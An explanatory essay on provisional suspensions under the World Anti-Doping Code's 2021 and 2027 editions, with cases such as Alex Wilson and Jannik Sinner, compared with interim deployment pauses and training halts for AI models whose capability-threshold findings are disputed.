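# Provisional suspensions in anti-doping and interim pauses for AI models in dispute

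## From a positive test to a final decision

A provisional suspension is a temporary bar on competing that an athlete can receive after a positive doping test, before anyone has decided whether they broke a rule. An anti-doping organisation, which is a sports federation, national agency or event organiser that applies the doping rules to athletes, imposes the suspension. The rules are in the *World Anti-Doping Code* (the Code), which the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) first adopted in 2003 and has revised several times since. The 2021 edition applies until the 2027 edition replaces it on 1 January 2027.

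Artificial intelligence raises a similar question. If a test suggests that an AI model has become dangerously capable, and its developer or someone else disputes the result, should the model stay in use during the dispute? The question became a practical one in June 2026, when a US government order took two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline for 18 days. Sport has dealt with its version for much longer, and has written rules, deadlines and a court of appeal for it.

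### From the sample to the first letter

An official collects the athlete's urine or blood and divides it between two bottles, the A sample and the B sample. According to UKAD's *Results Management*, a public guide by the British national agency, the laboratory analyses the A sample on arrival and freezes the B sample. A negative result on the A sample ends the process. An atypical finding is ambiguous, so the anti-doping organisation investigates it, usually without telling the athlete, before deciding whether to treat it as a positive. An adverse analytical finding is a positive result, in which an accredited laboratory reports that the sample contains a prohibited substance or shows evidence of a prohibited method.

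Before notifying the athlete of a positive finding, the organisation must run an initial review. WADA's *International Standard for Results Management*, a mandatory companion to the Code, contains the detailed rules. (The time limits below come from its 2027 version; the order of the steps is the same under the current rules.) The organisation checks whether the athlete has a medical exemption for the substance, whether a departure from the testing or laboratory standards caused the finding, and whether the substance entered the body by a permitted route, such as an inhaler or eye drops. The review is a filter for obvious mistakes rather than a trial. A procedural error ends the case only if it appears to have caused the positive result, and an athlete whose "permitted route" explanation fails at this stage can raise it again later.

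The 2027 Code also makes it harder for an organisation to drop a case quietly after the review. WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code and International Standards Implementation Guide* explains that this change follows recommendations by Eric Cottier, an independent prosecutor who examined the case of the Chinese swimmers, whose positive findings China's agency had closed without bringing charges. From 2027 an organisation that wants to close such a case must still notify the athlete, impose any compulsory suspension, and ask an outside expert for a written opinion. WADA expects such closures only in the rarest cases.

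If the review turns up nothing, the organisation writes to the athlete. Under the 2027 standard, it must do so within 21 days of the laboratory's finding. If it misses that deadline, the finding still stands, and WADA takes up the delay with the organisation. The letter sets out the possible violation and its consequences, the right to have the B sample analysed, the right to ask for the laboratory's documentation, and the chance to explain or to admit the violation. An athlete who admits the violation and accepts the proposed ban at this point can have the ban cut by a quarter.

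A provisional suspension also normally begins with the letter. Whether the suspension is compulsory depends mainly on the substance. Under the 2021 Code, the organisation must impose a compulsory suspension "promptly" upon or after the review and the notice, but WADA concedes that this often took a long time in practice. The 2027 Code ties the suspension to the first notice.

Two cases from 2026 illustrate how long an athlete can keep competing before a provisional suspension begins. On 5 September the International Testing Agency (ITA), which runs cycling's anti-doping programme for the sport's world federation, took a sample from the French para-cyclist Thomas Peyroton-Dartet at the world championships in Alabama. On 29 October, 54 days later, it announced a mandatory suspension and a positive finding for EPO, a hormone that raises the red blood cell count. He had won the world road race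 title two days after giving the sample, according to Cyclingnews' *Paralympic champion cyclist Thomas Peyroton-Dartet provisionally suspended after positive EPO test* (2026). Associated Press' *South African cyclist S’annara Grove provisionally suspended for failed doping test* (2026) reports a shorter wait. Grove gave her sample at the Commonwealth Games in Glasgow on 28 July, and the ITA announced her suspension 24 days later, on 21 August. Both riders could still challenge their suspensions when the ITA announced them, and neither announcement was a decision that the rider had broken a rule.

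### The B sample, the charge and the hearing

The B sample is the athlete's first real chance to contest the finding. The athlete asks the organisation to have the laboratory open the second bottle, and may attend or send a representative. WADA recommends that the laboratory open it within about a month of reporting the A result. The 2027 standard limits how long the athlete can delay this. An athlete who cannot make the scheduled date gets at least two alternatives, but if the two sides have not agreed on arrangements within 20 days of the request, the organisation tells the laboratory to go ahead and appoints an independent witness to check the container for tampering. The athlete also cannot put off the request while waiting for the paperwork on the A sample.

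If the B sample does not confirm the A sample, UKAD treats the test as negative. Any suspension based on the A result ends, and an athlete whom the organisers removed from a competition may rejoin it if it is still in progress and rejoining is practicable. WADA calls this outcome rare but gives no figure. The 2027 standard contains an exception. Presence of a substance in a sample and use of a substance are separate violations, so the organisation may drop the presence case, pursue a use case with the A result as evidence, and keep the suspension on that basis.

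If the B sample confirms the result, or the athlete never asks for it, the case continues. The organisation considers any explanation the athlete has offered and either closes the case, with reasons, or sends a letter of charge. The letter sets out the rule, the facts and the ban the organisation wants, which the Code calls a period of ineligibility. The athlete then has up to 20 days to accept or contest the charge. If the athlete doesn't respond, the organisation may treat this as acceptance of both the violation and the ban.

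An athlete who contests the charge gets a hearing before a single adjudicator or a panel of three. Nobody who investigated the case may judge it. The athlete can bring a lawyer, present evidence and question witnesses, and the decision should normally follow within two months of the hearing. The hearing is the first point at which someone independent of the organisation has to decide whether the athlete broke a rule.

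The loser can appeal. International-level athletes appeal to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), a tribunal in Lausanne, which hears the case afresh and generally owes no deference to the panel below. Other athletes appeal to a national body first, and the 2027 Code gives them a new right to appeal that body's decision to CAS. WADA can also appeal, even if the athlete won the first hearing. Parties can challenge a CAS award only before the Swiss Federal Tribunal, Switzerland's highest court, which can set it aside on narrow grounds such as an improperly constituted panel or a denial of the right to be heard. Parties take about 6% of CAS decisions there each year, according to CAS.

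### Why the answer takes months

WADA's guideline is that organisations should get from the notice to the end of the first hearing within six months, but only severe or repeated failures to do so have consequences for an organisation. CAS says an appeal takes six to nine months on average. An athlete who fights a case through both stages can therefore expect to wait a year or more after the notice, plus the weeks between the sample and the notice. CAS can speed up a case when a competition is close, and it can suspend a decision until it has heard the appeal.

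Some of this time goes on booking a laboratory and finding a panel whose members have no stake in the case. Sport Integrity Australia's *The process at a glance* lists the complexity of the alleged violation, how much athletes and their lawyers help the agency, and new lines of inquiry as factors that affect how long a case takes.

But much of the delay probably comes from establishing how the substance got into the athlete's body. This question often remains after the B sample has confirmed the finding, and the length of the ban depends on the answer. For the more serious class of substances, the 2021 Code sets a ban of four years unless the athlete can establish that the violation was not intentional. UKAD notes that this usually means showing how the substance entered the body. An athlete who suspects a contaminated supplement has to find the product and have it tested. With four years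 at stake, the athlete has good reason to try, and deciding the case without waiting for the results would be faster but less fair.

The season continues while the facts are still unknown, and the organisation's decision whether to suspend the athlete determines who would be harmed by a mistake. If it suspends an athlete who did nothing wrong, the athlete misses races that can't be rerun. If it lets a doped athlete compete, the other competitors lose places, prize money and perhaps selection for a team. The same problem arises with every interim measure, meaning any temporary order that applies while a dispute is undecided.

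The Code offers some remedy to both rivals and suspended athletes. If a panel later finds a violation, the athlete generally forfeits results from the date of the sample onwards, so a rival can still receive a medal, though months late and without the podium ceremony. An athlete who has served a provisional suspension gets that time credited against any eventual ban, but this doesn't help an athlete whom the panel clears, because there is no ban to shorten.

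The closest figure for how often a suspension falls on the wrong person is in WADA's guide to the 2027 rules. Between 2021 and 2024, WADA reviewed roughly 3,000 cases a year, and decisions that the athlete bore "No Fault or Negligence" averaged fewer than 19 a year, well under one per cent. This is some evidence that suspensions seldom fall on blameless athletes, but it isn't an error rate. It leaves out athletes whom a panel found to have committed no violation, and the 3,000 cases include some in which nobody was provisionally suspended. It also misses blameless athletes who can't prove "no fault". They must show that they could not reasonably have known or suspected the violation even with the utmost caution, which is hard to do without tracing the source of the substance.

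### The counterpart in AI

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability in an AI model at which extra duties or limits apply. A threshold might be that the model gives someone without scientific training substantial help in making a biological weapon, or that it can break into well-defended computer networks on its own. A threshold finding is the conclusion that a particular model has crossed a threshold, and it roughly corresponds to the adverse analytical finding in anti-doping.

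Several kinds of body can make a threshold finding. The developer is usually in the best position, since it has the model before anyone else and can test it with the safeguards off, but it also has a financial interest in the result. An outside evaluator can make a finding if the developer grants enough access. So can a government institute with its own testers. A treaty body could too, if states set one up and gave it the power, but none now adjudicates threshold findings. A developer in one country and a government institute in another, for example, would therefore have no equivalent of CAS to settle a dispute between them.

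AI evaluations leave plenty to dispute. A doping laboratory looks for a molecule, using methods that WADA has standardised across laboratories, whereas an evaluator of an AI model has to infer an ability from behaviour. The evaluator usually has to rely on a substitute task, because letting a model help build a real weapon would be too dangerous. The same model can do much better with well-designed prompts, extra software tools or more computing time, so a low score may be due to a poor test rather than a weak model. The result also depends on which version of the model is tested. A model may look dangerous with its safeguards removed and harmless in the form that customers use, until someone finds a jailbreak, a way of prompting it that gets past those safeguards. Thresholds also tend to contain words like "substantial", which reasonable people will interpret differently even when they agree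 on every test score.

Retesting an AI model is less conclusive than testing an athlete's B sample. It is easier in one respect, because the second evaluator can work on an exact copy of the model. But two evaluators who use different prompts and tools may get different answers without either making a mistake.

Defining what an interim measure would stop also takes more care with AI models than it does in sport. A deployment pause temporarily stops or limits the use of a trained model. It can be total or cover only some customers or functions. The model itself does not change, and the developer can restore access when the dispute ends. A training halt temporarily stops the training run that is producing or improving a model. Current users lose nothing and may never notice.

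A developer may still train a more capable successor during a deployment pause, or sell its existing model during a training halt. A deployment pause limits what outsiders can do with an ability the model may already have, whereas a training halt keeps a model from becoming more capable while its current abilities are still in dispute. A mistaken deployment pause hurts customers who have built their work around the model and reduces the developer's revenue. A mistaken training halt mostly hurts the developer, whose computers sit idle while competitors gain ground.

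A deployment pause also works only if the developer still controls access to the model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), anyone with a copy can keep running it, even if the developer or a government orders a pause.

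## When suspension is mandatory, optional or voluntary

Article 7.4 of the Code contains the rules on provisional suspension. The organisation must suspend the athlete after some findings and may do so after others. An athlete can also accept a suspension voluntarily. WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* (2026) keeps this structure but changes some of the details, and a marked-up copy shows how it differs from the 2021 edition.

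| Finding or violation | 2021 Code | 2027 Code |
|---|---|---|
| Positive test for a substance that is neither a specified substance nor a substance of abuse | Mandatory, "promptly upon or after" the review and notice | Mandatory, with the notice |
| Positive test for a substance of abuse that is not a specified substance | Mandatory | Optional |
| Positive test for a specified substance | Optional | Optional |
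| Adverse finding from a biological passport (a record of an athlete's blood or urine values over time) | Mandatory, "promptly upon or after" the review and notice | Mandatory with the charge, optional before it |
| Other violations, such as refusing a test or trafficking | Optional | Optional |
| Taking part in sport while banned or suspended | Not covered | Optional |

A specified substance, such as the ephedrine in some cold remedies, is one that an athlete is more likely to have taken for reasons other than improving performance. All other prohibited substances, including anabolic steroids and EPO, are non-specified. Prohibited methods are also divided into specified and non-specified.

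### Why the substance decides

Athletes are less likely to take non-specified substances by accident, and people more often associate them with deliberate doping, according to *The 2027 World Anti-Doping Code*, a guide to the new rules by the law firm Bird & Bird. The class of substance is therefore a proxy for how likely it is that the athlete doped on purpose and how serious the doping was, neither of which the organisation can know yet.

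On the day of the notice, the organisation knows what the laboratory found and that the initial review turned up no obvious mistake. It seldom knows how the substance got into the athlete's body, and finding out can take months. But it does know the class of the substance, which doesn't depend on how famous the athlete is. So the suspension is based on the class, and nobody weighs the individual case at the start. An athlete with a steroid finding and a plausible story about a contaminated supplement gets the same suspension as one with no explanation, and has to produce evidence afterwards to get it lifted.

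The Code uses the same distinction to determine who has to prove intent. WADA's *2027 Code & IS Update Process*, a summary of the changes in the second draft, describes the current scheme. An athlete who tests positive for a non-specified substance must disprove intent to avoid a four-year ban. For most specified substances, the ban starts at two years, and the anti-doping organisation must prove intent to raise it to four. A positive test for a non-specified substance therefore puts the athlete at a disadvantage both in the suspension and later in the burden of proof.

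One argument for a fixed rule is equal treatment. Teitler (2024), legal director of the Dutch anti-doping authority, makes this argument on its behalf in *CHINADA decision Chinese swimmers & the World Anti-Doping Code*. He defends strict liability, the principle that a valid positive test is a violation whatever the athlete intended. He concedes that it can seem harsh, but argues that exceptions outside the Code would create a double standard and that athletes would stop trusting the system. The same reasoning applies to suspensions. A national agency that could choose whether to suspend its own country's medal prospects would be under pressure to find reasons not to.

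Teitler also explains why organisations dislike the rule. He writes that probably all of them would want to assess the circumstances of a case before doing something that might harm an athlete irreparably, and that a suspension before the Olympic Games can make an athlete miss the qualifying events. A compulsory suspension prevents that assessment when it would most help an innocent athlete.

A substance's class can also be a poor guide to a particular finding. Clenbuterol makes livestock more muscular, and people can ingest it by eating meat from treated animals. Teitler recounts that five footballers were provisionally suspended after testing positive for it at the CONCACAF Gold Cup in June 2011. The Mexican federation declined to punish them. WADA appealed, then withdrew the appeal after FIFA, football's world federation, studied meat contamination at its Under-17 World Cup in Mexico.

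The remedy did not leave the decision to individual organisations. Since June 2019, laboratories have been able to report low concentrations of known meat contaminants as atypical findings rather than positives. An atypical finding does not trigger a mandatory suspension, so an athlete with a trace of clenbuterol can keep competing while the organisation investigates. The change came about eight years after the first warnings, and it helps only with contaminants that WADA already recognises.

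### Substances of abuse and other optional cases

The 2027 Code makes a second adjustment of this kind for substances of abuse. Sport Resolutions' *WADA publishes Guidance Note for Anti-Doping Organizations regarding Substances of Abuse* explains that WADA uses this label for prohibited drugs that people frequently abuse outside sport. Examples include cocaine and ecstasy. Under the 2021 Code, an athlete who takes such a drug out of competition, for reasons unrelated to sport, gets a three-month ban, or one month with a treatment programme.

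A compulsory suspension can last longer than a ban this short. WADA's guideline allows six months from the notice to the end of the first hearing, so an athlete who contested the case could be suspended for six months while waiting for a one-month ban. The 2021 Code lets a panel end the suspension if the athlete establishes a right to the shorter ban, but organisations told WADA that they found it difficult to impose the suspension, hear the application and decide it within a month. The 2027 Code makes the suspension optional and fixes the ban for a first violation of this type at two months.

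The change depends on the substance, so it also covers more serious cases. Bird & Bird note that an athlete who takes a substance of abuse during competition, again for reasons unrelated to performance, will face a ban of between six months and two years. The organisation will be able to suspend such an athlete provisionally but will not have to.

Article 7.4.2 allows an organisation to adopt rules for optional suspensions, including ones imposed before the B sample is analysed, but sets no test for when to use them. New Zealand's 2027 rules, in the Sport Integrity Commission's *Article 7*, are just as open. The Commission may impose an optional suspension, and it can generally lift one at its discretion until the country's Sports Tribunal decides the case.

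Suspension is optional for some serious violations, including trafficking, tampering with a test and giving a prohibited substance to an athlete. The rules probably leave these to the organisation's judgement because they often involve no laboratory result. The evidence might be a parcel, a set of messages or a witness. The category of substance doesn't show how reliable a witness is, so someone has to look at the individual case.

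### When the suspension starts

The word "promptly" in the 2021 text left room for delay. WADA's *Working Group on the Cottier Report Implementation* (December 2024) recommended a limit of ten days between the notice and a mandatory suspension. The final 2027 text removes that interval. The notice is due within 21 days of the laboratory's finding, so the athlete should be suspended by then. The working group's limits would have allowed 31 days. Neither figure includes the time the laboratory needs to analyse the sample.

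The suspension therefore begins before anyone opens the B sample. Waiting for the B result would protect the rare athlete whose B sample does not match the A sample, but it would also let all the others compete for another month or so. The B result would not help an athlete who swallowed the substance unknowingly, because both samples contain the same urine.

In a biological passport case, the organisation tracks values in the athlete's blood or urine over months or years, and experts look for a pattern that points to doping. The organisation does not have to find a prohibited substance, and there is no B sample to refute the pattern. The athlete can instead offer an explanation, such as an illness, before the experts reach a final view.

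The 2027 Code makes the suspension mandatory only when this review is over and the organisation sends the charge, though a comment allows an optional suspension earlier. So an athlete with an abnormal passport normally gets to explain it before a mandatory suspension, whereas an athlete with a steroid finding is already suspended when the argument about the explanation starts. The Code gives no reason for the difference, but it makes sense if a passport leaves more room for innocent explanations than a laboratory's identification of a steroid does.

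Several bodies may have to suspend an athlete over the same finding: the event organiser for its event, the body selecting a team for that selection, the international federation, and whichever organisation is handling the case. Under the 2027 Code, an event organiser's suspension that is still in place when the event ends continues afterwards, and the athlete can ask a hearing panel of the international federation to lift it.

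If an organisation fails to impose a mandatory suspension, someone else has to challenge that. Both editions of the Code allow an appeal against a decision not to suspend, and the 2027 Code sends it to a single CAS arbitrator. A committee that reviewed the handling of the Chinese cases for World Aquatics, swimming's world federation, knew of no international federation that had ever appealed over a provisional suspension (*Report of the Anti-Doping Review Committee*).

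### If the B sample does not confirm the finding

Under Article 7.4.5, if an athlete's provisional suspension is based on an A sample and the B sample does not confirm the result, the organisation can no longer provisionally suspend the athlete for the presence of the substance, a violation under Article 2.1. The suspension ends without an application from the athlete, whether the athlete or the organisation requested the B sample analysis. The rule is the same in both editions.

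A negative B sample ends the case based on the laboratory's finding that a prohibited substance was present, but it doesn't establish that the athlete was clean. The organisation can still pursue a case that the athlete used a prohibited substance and keep the athlete suspended on that ground.

An athlete or team can rejoin an event only if they can do so "without otherwise affecting the Event". Suppose a swimmer has to leave a championship on Monday and her B sample comes back negative on Thursday. She can swim in a relay on Friday. But if she missed Wednesday's heats for her main event, putting her in the final would mean removing someone who qualified or changing the race, and the Code does not require the organiser to do either.

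### Accepting a suspension voluntarily

If the organisation chooses not to suspend an athlete, the athlete can still accept a provisional suspension under Article 7.4.4. The athlete must accept in writing to earn credit, and from then on the suspension has the same effect as a compulsory one. According to a comment in both editions, accepting is not an admission and nobody may hold it against the athlete.

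After a positive test, an athlete can accept a voluntary suspension until ten days after the B sample result (or after giving up the right to a B sample) or until the day they next compete, whichever is later. If the B result arrives on 10 May and the next race is on 6 June, the athlete has until 6 June to decide. If the next race is on 12 May, the limit is 20 May, so the athlete could run that race and accept a suspension the following week. Coaches and other people the rules cover have ten days from the notice.

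An athlete who expects a ban has good reason to accept a voluntary suspension early. The ban normally starts on the date of the hearing decision, but each day of voluntary suspension before then shortens it. Competing in the meantime gains little, because the athlete generally forfeits any results from the date of the sample onwards. An athlete who expects to win the case has more reason to keep competing, since the results would stand if the panel found no violation.

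Under Article 10.13.2, athletes get no credit for time before the provisional suspension formally takes effect, even if they chose not to compete or their team had already dropped them.

An athlete who voluntarily accepts a suspension can withdraw that acceptance at any time, but then loses all credit for the days already served. Without this rule, a skier could accept a suspension in April, withdraw the acceptance in November and count the off-season towards a ban. Some AI developers have also paused models voluntarily, but there was no later ban to deduct the time from.

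### Credit for time served

If an athlete respects a provisional suspension, the Code deducts its full length from any later ban, whether the suspension was mandatory, optional or voluntary.

In a hypothetical case, a runner receives notice of a steroid finding on 1 March 2027, and the organisation suspends her the same day. On 1 August, a panel finds a violation and imposes a 12-month ban starting that day, which would normally run until 31 July 2028. Because she gets credit for the five months she has already been suspended, the ban ends on 29 February 2028. She can compete again on 1 March, a year after the suspension began.

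If she had run a race in June 2027 despite the suspension, she would have lost the result and all credit for the time served, and the ban would have lasted until 31 July 2028. If the suspension had been voluntary and she had withdrawn her acceptance on 1 June, the ban would also have ended on 31 July 2028. She would have spent 15 months out of competition, with no credit for three of them, and would normally have forfeited her results from June and July.

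Suppose instead that the panel clears her on 1 August 2027. She has missed the same five months of racing and gets nothing in return. The same is true of an athlete who committed a violation but bore no fault, since that athlete gets no ban either. An athlete who is banned for two months after a five-month suspension can be credited with only two of those months and has served three too many. The 2027 Code tries to prevent this last outcome by allowing the organisation to lift a mandatory suspension once it exceeds the ban in the letter of charge.

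Deducting the full length of a suspension from a later ban is reasonable, because a suspended athlete faces nearly the same restrictions as a banned one. Under either edition, the athlete may not compete or otherwise take part in activities that federations and their clubs organise. The 2027 text also explicitly prohibits coaching, holding office in a sports body and receiving most payments from one. A club may still pay an athlete under an employment contract. The athlete may also go running with friends or accept money from a personal sponsor, as long as no sports body arranges the payment.

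The Code has a separate rule for slow cases. If the athlete can show that other people caused substantial delays, the panel may start the ban earlier, as far back as the date of the sample. This helps an athlete who was never suspended and so has no credit, but the athlete forfeits every result from the backdated period. A 2027 comment limits the backdating to the length of the delay that others caused.

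### Dropping a positive finding

A mandatory suspension has no effect if the organisation quietly closes the case before imposing it. Article 7.8 of the 2027 Code therefore requires the organisation to consult an outside expert, called the independent review expert, before closing a case. In 2021 China's anti-doping agency closed the cases of 23 swimmers without suspending them. The Cottier report later concluded that suspension had been mandatory, in a passage quoted in Swimming World's *Final Report on Chinese Doping Cases Casts Blame on CHINADA*. WADA's working group on the report then proposed the independent review expert.

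Any mandatory suspension begins before the expert studies the organisation's full file, so the athlete cannot compete during the review. WADA and the other bodies with a right of appeal get a copy of the request, so they learn of the plan before the organisation carries it out.

The expert decides only whether "public policy or other compelling reasons" justify departing from the normal process, taking into account the effect on clean athletes. WADA reserves the procedure for cases in which most people involved in sport would consider the normal process unconscionable. Its example is a group of athletes who probably all took in a substance from the same contaminated source and have a reasonable chance of showing they were not at fault. A single athlete with a contamination defence would ordinarily have to apply to have the suspension lifted and then argue the defence at a hearing.

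The expert's written opinion is not binding. The organisation makes the final decision in writing, and parties with a right of appeal can take that decision directly to CAS. If CAS overturns a decision to drop the case, it can rule on the alleged violation itself or send the case back to the organisation.

If an organisation drops a case without asking the expert, or against the expert's advice, and an appeal then establishes a violation, the organisation must pay the costs and reasonable legal fees of those who appealed. WADA may also open proceedings against it for breaking the Code. These penalties apply only if someone appeals and wins, but Article 7.8 makes an appeal more likely by giving the other parties notice of the case and an expert's opinion to rely on.

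## How an athlete gets a suspension lifted

Under both editions of the Code, an athlete can apply to have a mandatory suspension lifted before the full hearing, and in practice has to produce the evidence for lifting it. The editions differ on what that evidence must show, how strong it must be and who assesses it.

| | 2021 Code | 2027 Code |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for lifting | A contaminated product was likely involved, or the athlete qualifies for the reduced ban for a substance of abuse | The case is likely to end in no violation, no fault, or a reprimand without a ban for a contaminated source; or the time served would exceed the ban in the letter of charge |
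| Meaning of "likely" | Not defined | A well-founded assertion, somewhat below the balance of probability |
| First decision | Hearing panel | The organisation, or a hearing panel if the organisation has no power to lift |
| Athlete's appeal against a refusal | None on the contamination ground | To a single CAS arbitrator |

### What the athlete has to show

Under the 2021 Code, most athletes can get a provisional suspension lifted only on the ground that a contaminated product was involved. This means a product containing a prohibited substance that neither the label nor a reasonable internet search would reveal. An athlete who picked up a steroid from someone else's skin has not used such a product, so even a blameless athlete in that position has no ground for lifting the suspension.

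The 2027 grounds depend mainly on how the case is likely to end. This helps athletes with unusual explanations but may hurt some with ordinary ones. Suppose a runner took a contaminated supplement without checking it. Under the 2021 Code, she only has to show that contamination is likely, even if a panel later bans her for six months for carelessness. Under the 2027 Code, she has to show that the contamination is likely to result in no ban. If a six-month ban looks likely, she stays suspended unless her time under suspension would exceed the ban the organisation seeks.

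The 2027 Code also lowers the standard of proof. The cases below all began under the older rules, so tribunals used the balance of probability, meaning the athlete's explanation had to be more likely true than false. In a comment to the 2027 text, WADA defines "likely" as "a well-founded assertion", which is somewhat less than the balance of probability but "substantially more than mere possibility or plausibility". The athlete needs concrete evidence, such as a test on the remaining tablets or a receipt with a batch number.

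The comment does not give a percentage. Presumably, a panel could lift the suspension if it saw a 45% chance of a no-fault finding, but not if it saw a 10% chance. So a panel may lift a suspension even when it expects the athlete to lose the case. That makes sense early on, when the athlete has had only days or weeks to look for the source of the substance, but some of these athletes will turn out to have doped.

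### Who decides and who can appeal

Under the 2021 Code, an organisation can suspend an athlete only if its rules offer a provisional hearing, either before the suspension or soon after it starts, or a full hearing on a fast timetable. A hearing panel decides whether to lift a mandatory suspension.

The 2027 Code replaces this with an application to the organisation handling the case. Each organisation must set out its chosen procedure in its rules. It can reserve the decision for itself, in which case an athlete who loses goes straight to CAS. Or it can give the athlete the option of trying again at its hearing panel before going to CAS. If an organisation has no power to lift suspensions, the athlete applies directly to a hearing panel. In New Zealand, for example, athletes will apply to the Sports Tribunal under the Sport Integrity Commission's 2027 rules, and whichever side loses can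 appeal to CAS.

The organisation that suspended the athlete already has the file, so it can decide quickly whether to lift the suspension. But it may be reluctant to reverse a decision it made perhaps only days earlier. A national agency may instead favour its own country's athletes. The right of appeal is a check on both tendencies.

The athlete, the international federation and WADA are among those who can appeal a decision to lift a suspension, keep it or not impose one. A single CAS arbitrator hears the appeal. The athlete must first have applied to have the suspension lifted, but the other parties can go to CAS at once, even if a hearing panel could still have considered the matter. Anyone who appeals must notify WADA, or the appeal is inadmissible. If the athlete appeals, WADA has ten days after learning of the other side's answer to ask to take part.

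An appeal over the suspension does not justify delaying the main case. Without this rule, an athlete whose suspension had been lifted could use a long appeal to keep competing, and a suspended athlete who appealed might wait longer for the hearing that could clear them.

The 2027 Code also removes an imbalance in who can appeal. Under the 2021 edition, an athlete could not appeal if the panel rejected their contamination claim, but a federation or WADA could appeal if the panel accepted it. The Swiss sprinter Alex Wilson lost his place at the Tokyo Olympics through such an appeal.

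### The Alex Wilson case

Wilson had qualified for the 100 and 200 metres in Tokyo. On 15 March 2021 he gave a urine sample out of competition, and the laboratory in Lausanne found a breakdown product of trenbolone, an anabolic steroid. The B sample confirmed it. Swiss Anti-Doping notified and suspended him on 28 April. The Court of Arbitration for Sport's award, *World Athletics v. Alex Wilson, Swiss Anti-Doping & Swiss Olympic*, covers the rest of the case.

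Wilson challenged the suspension on 7 May. He blamed beef from a Jamaican restaurant in Las Vegas, where he had eaten about 500 grams of oxtail and six beef patties four days before the test and another 500 grams of oxtail the next day. American farmers legally use trenbolone to make cattle grow. Wilson supplied a sworn statement from the restaurant's owner and cited other athletes whose trenbolone findings WADA or the US agency had attributed to meat.

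The Disciplinary Chamber of Swiss Olympic, the country's Olympic committee, lifted the suspension temporarily on 18 May, partly because the outdoor season was about to start. Swiss Anti-Doping accepted this and called no expert to dispute the beef explanation. On 2 July the Chamber lifted the suspension permanently.

World Athletics, the sport's world federation, had not taken part in the case and learned of the decision on 8 July. It received the last laboratory documents on 16 July and appealed on 22 July, the day before the opening ceremony. WADA filed its own appeal two days later. The World Aquatics review committee knew of no such appeal by a federation. A temporary CAS panel for the Games heard both appeals by video on 25 July.

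Wilson first argued that the panel had no power to hear the case. It could take only disputes that arose during the Games or in the ten days before them, and World Athletics had known of the decision before then. The panel replied that there was no dispute until World Athletics had the full file and could judge whether to object. Wilson also relied on a Swiss rule that made the Chamber's decision final. The panel read that rule as barring further objections within Switzerland, not an appeal to CAS.

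The main issue was the Chamber's test. The Chamber had found that contaminated beef "could have" caused the positive result, but the rules required Wilson to show that it probably had. The Chamber used the right standard of proof, asking whether the evidence favoured Wilson's version, but applied it to the wrong proposition. An athlete could prove conclusively that some beef contains trenbolone and that he ate beef. That would show that beef could explain the finding, but the probable explanation might still be something else. The panel treated the mistake as an error of law and set the decision aside.

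The panel also criticised the Chamber for taking the approaching Olympics into account. The Chamber had thought it disproportionate to keep Wilson suspended with the Games so close. The panel called such considerations worthy but irrelevant, because the rule on lifting a suspension did not include them. (Another CAS panel gave the harm of missing an Olympics far more weight the following February, in the case of the Russian skater Kamila Valieva.)

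Wilson wanted the case to go back to the Chamber. The panel instead decided for itself whether beef was the likely cause, and it had evidence the Chamber had never seen. Christiane Ayotte, an expert on how the body processes trenbolone, called the beef explanation "extremely unlikely". Farmers implant the drug in the animal's ear, which slaughterhouses throw away, and properly treated beef contains at most about 0.1 nanograms per gram. She estimated that the first day's meals would therefore have given Wilson no more than 85 nanograms, which his body would have cleared within 24 hours. But his urine still contained about 1.5 nanograms per millilitre when he gave the sample.

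Bradley Johnson, a meat scientist at Texas Tech University, said that implants were not mistakenly placed in the tail or muscle in American beef production. The tail has a poor blood supply, so an implant there would not help the animal grow, and inspectors or the cook would notice the damaged meat. He added that the restaurant's photograph of the meat showed a brand linked to a producer of hormone-free cattle.

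Wilson had a written report from Pascal Kintz, a toxicologist who had tested his beard hair. Kintz thought the low concentration was consistent with either a contaminated meal or the last traces of a course of doping. He favored the meal explanation because Wilson had tested negative on 25 March, ten days after the positive sample, and a 25-milligram dose can remain detectable for 32 days. But he concluded only that it was "possible" to attribute the finding to beef.

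On 27 July the panel reinstated the suspension with immediate effect, four days before the 100-metre heats. Wilson had been suspended for 20 days in the spring and free to compete for the next 70. The panel left the Chamber to decide whether he had doped and whether he was at fault.

Wilson had three days between the appeal and the hearing. He complained that he could not get his expert to attend, had too little time to answer Ayotte and Johnson, and had to pay for a second round. The panel accepted that he could not reasonably have prepared a reply, but it had to decide before he raced. The Chamber had received expert evidence only from Wilson's side, whereas at CAS only his opponents' experts gave evidence in person. The panel's ruling on the legal test doesn't depend on this imbalance, but its assessment of the beef might have changed if Kintz had been able to respond.

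The Chamber's decision would also fail under the 2027 Code, because a "mere possibility" is still not enough. Wilson would have had to meet a slightly lower standard at CAS, but would probably still have failed because of Ayotte's evidence.

### Jannik Sinner

The International Tennis Integrity Agency (ITIA), which runs anti-doping in professional tennis, allows more grounds for lifting a suspension than the two in the 2021 Code. Under its *Tennis Anti-Doping Programme*, a player can rely on a contaminated product or a substance of abuse, but also on an obvious flaw in the case, a likely finding of no fault, or circumstances that make the suspension clearly unfair. The unfairness ground is only for truly exceptional cases, and missing a particular tournament does not qualify. The chair of the sport's Independent Tribunal decides each application alone. A player who loses can apply again only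 with important new evidence or after some other significant change.

Jannik Sinner, an Italian player ranked first in the world by that summer, used this procedure twice in April 2024. He had tested positive for clostebol, an anabolic steroid, on 10 March at Indian Wells in California and again on 18 March before the Miami Open. The Independent Tribunal (2024) set out his explanation. His fitness coach had bought a spray containing clostebol at an Italian pharmacy to treat cuts. Sinner's physiotherapist cut a finger at Indian Wells, used the spray every morning from 5 to 13 March, and massaged Sinner every day without gloves. Sinner had small cuts and sores from a skin condition.

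The ITIA notified Sinner of the first finding on 4 April and suspended him. He applied to have the suspension lifted the same day, and the chair, Mark Hovell, lifted it on 5 April without an oral hearing. Hovell relied on Sinner's uncontested account, a statement from the laboratory and written arguments from both sides. Sport Resolutions' *International Tennis Integrity Agency v Jannik Sinner* notes that this left Sinner free to play everywhere, including at the Paris Olympics.

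Sinner received the second notice and a second suspension on 17 April, and applied again that day to have the suspension lifted. This time Hovell also had a research article from the laboratory. He was satisfied that a finding of no fault would probably eliminate any ban, and he lifted the suspension on 20 April, though another paragraph of the tribunal's decision gives the date as 24 April. If the earlier date is correct, Sinner was suspended for four days in all.

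Sinner probably needed the extra ground in the tennis rules. The spray did not count as a contaminated product under the Code, because its canister listed clostebol. On a strict reading, the 2021 Code would have given him no way to get the suspension lifted, although the 2027 Code would allow it.

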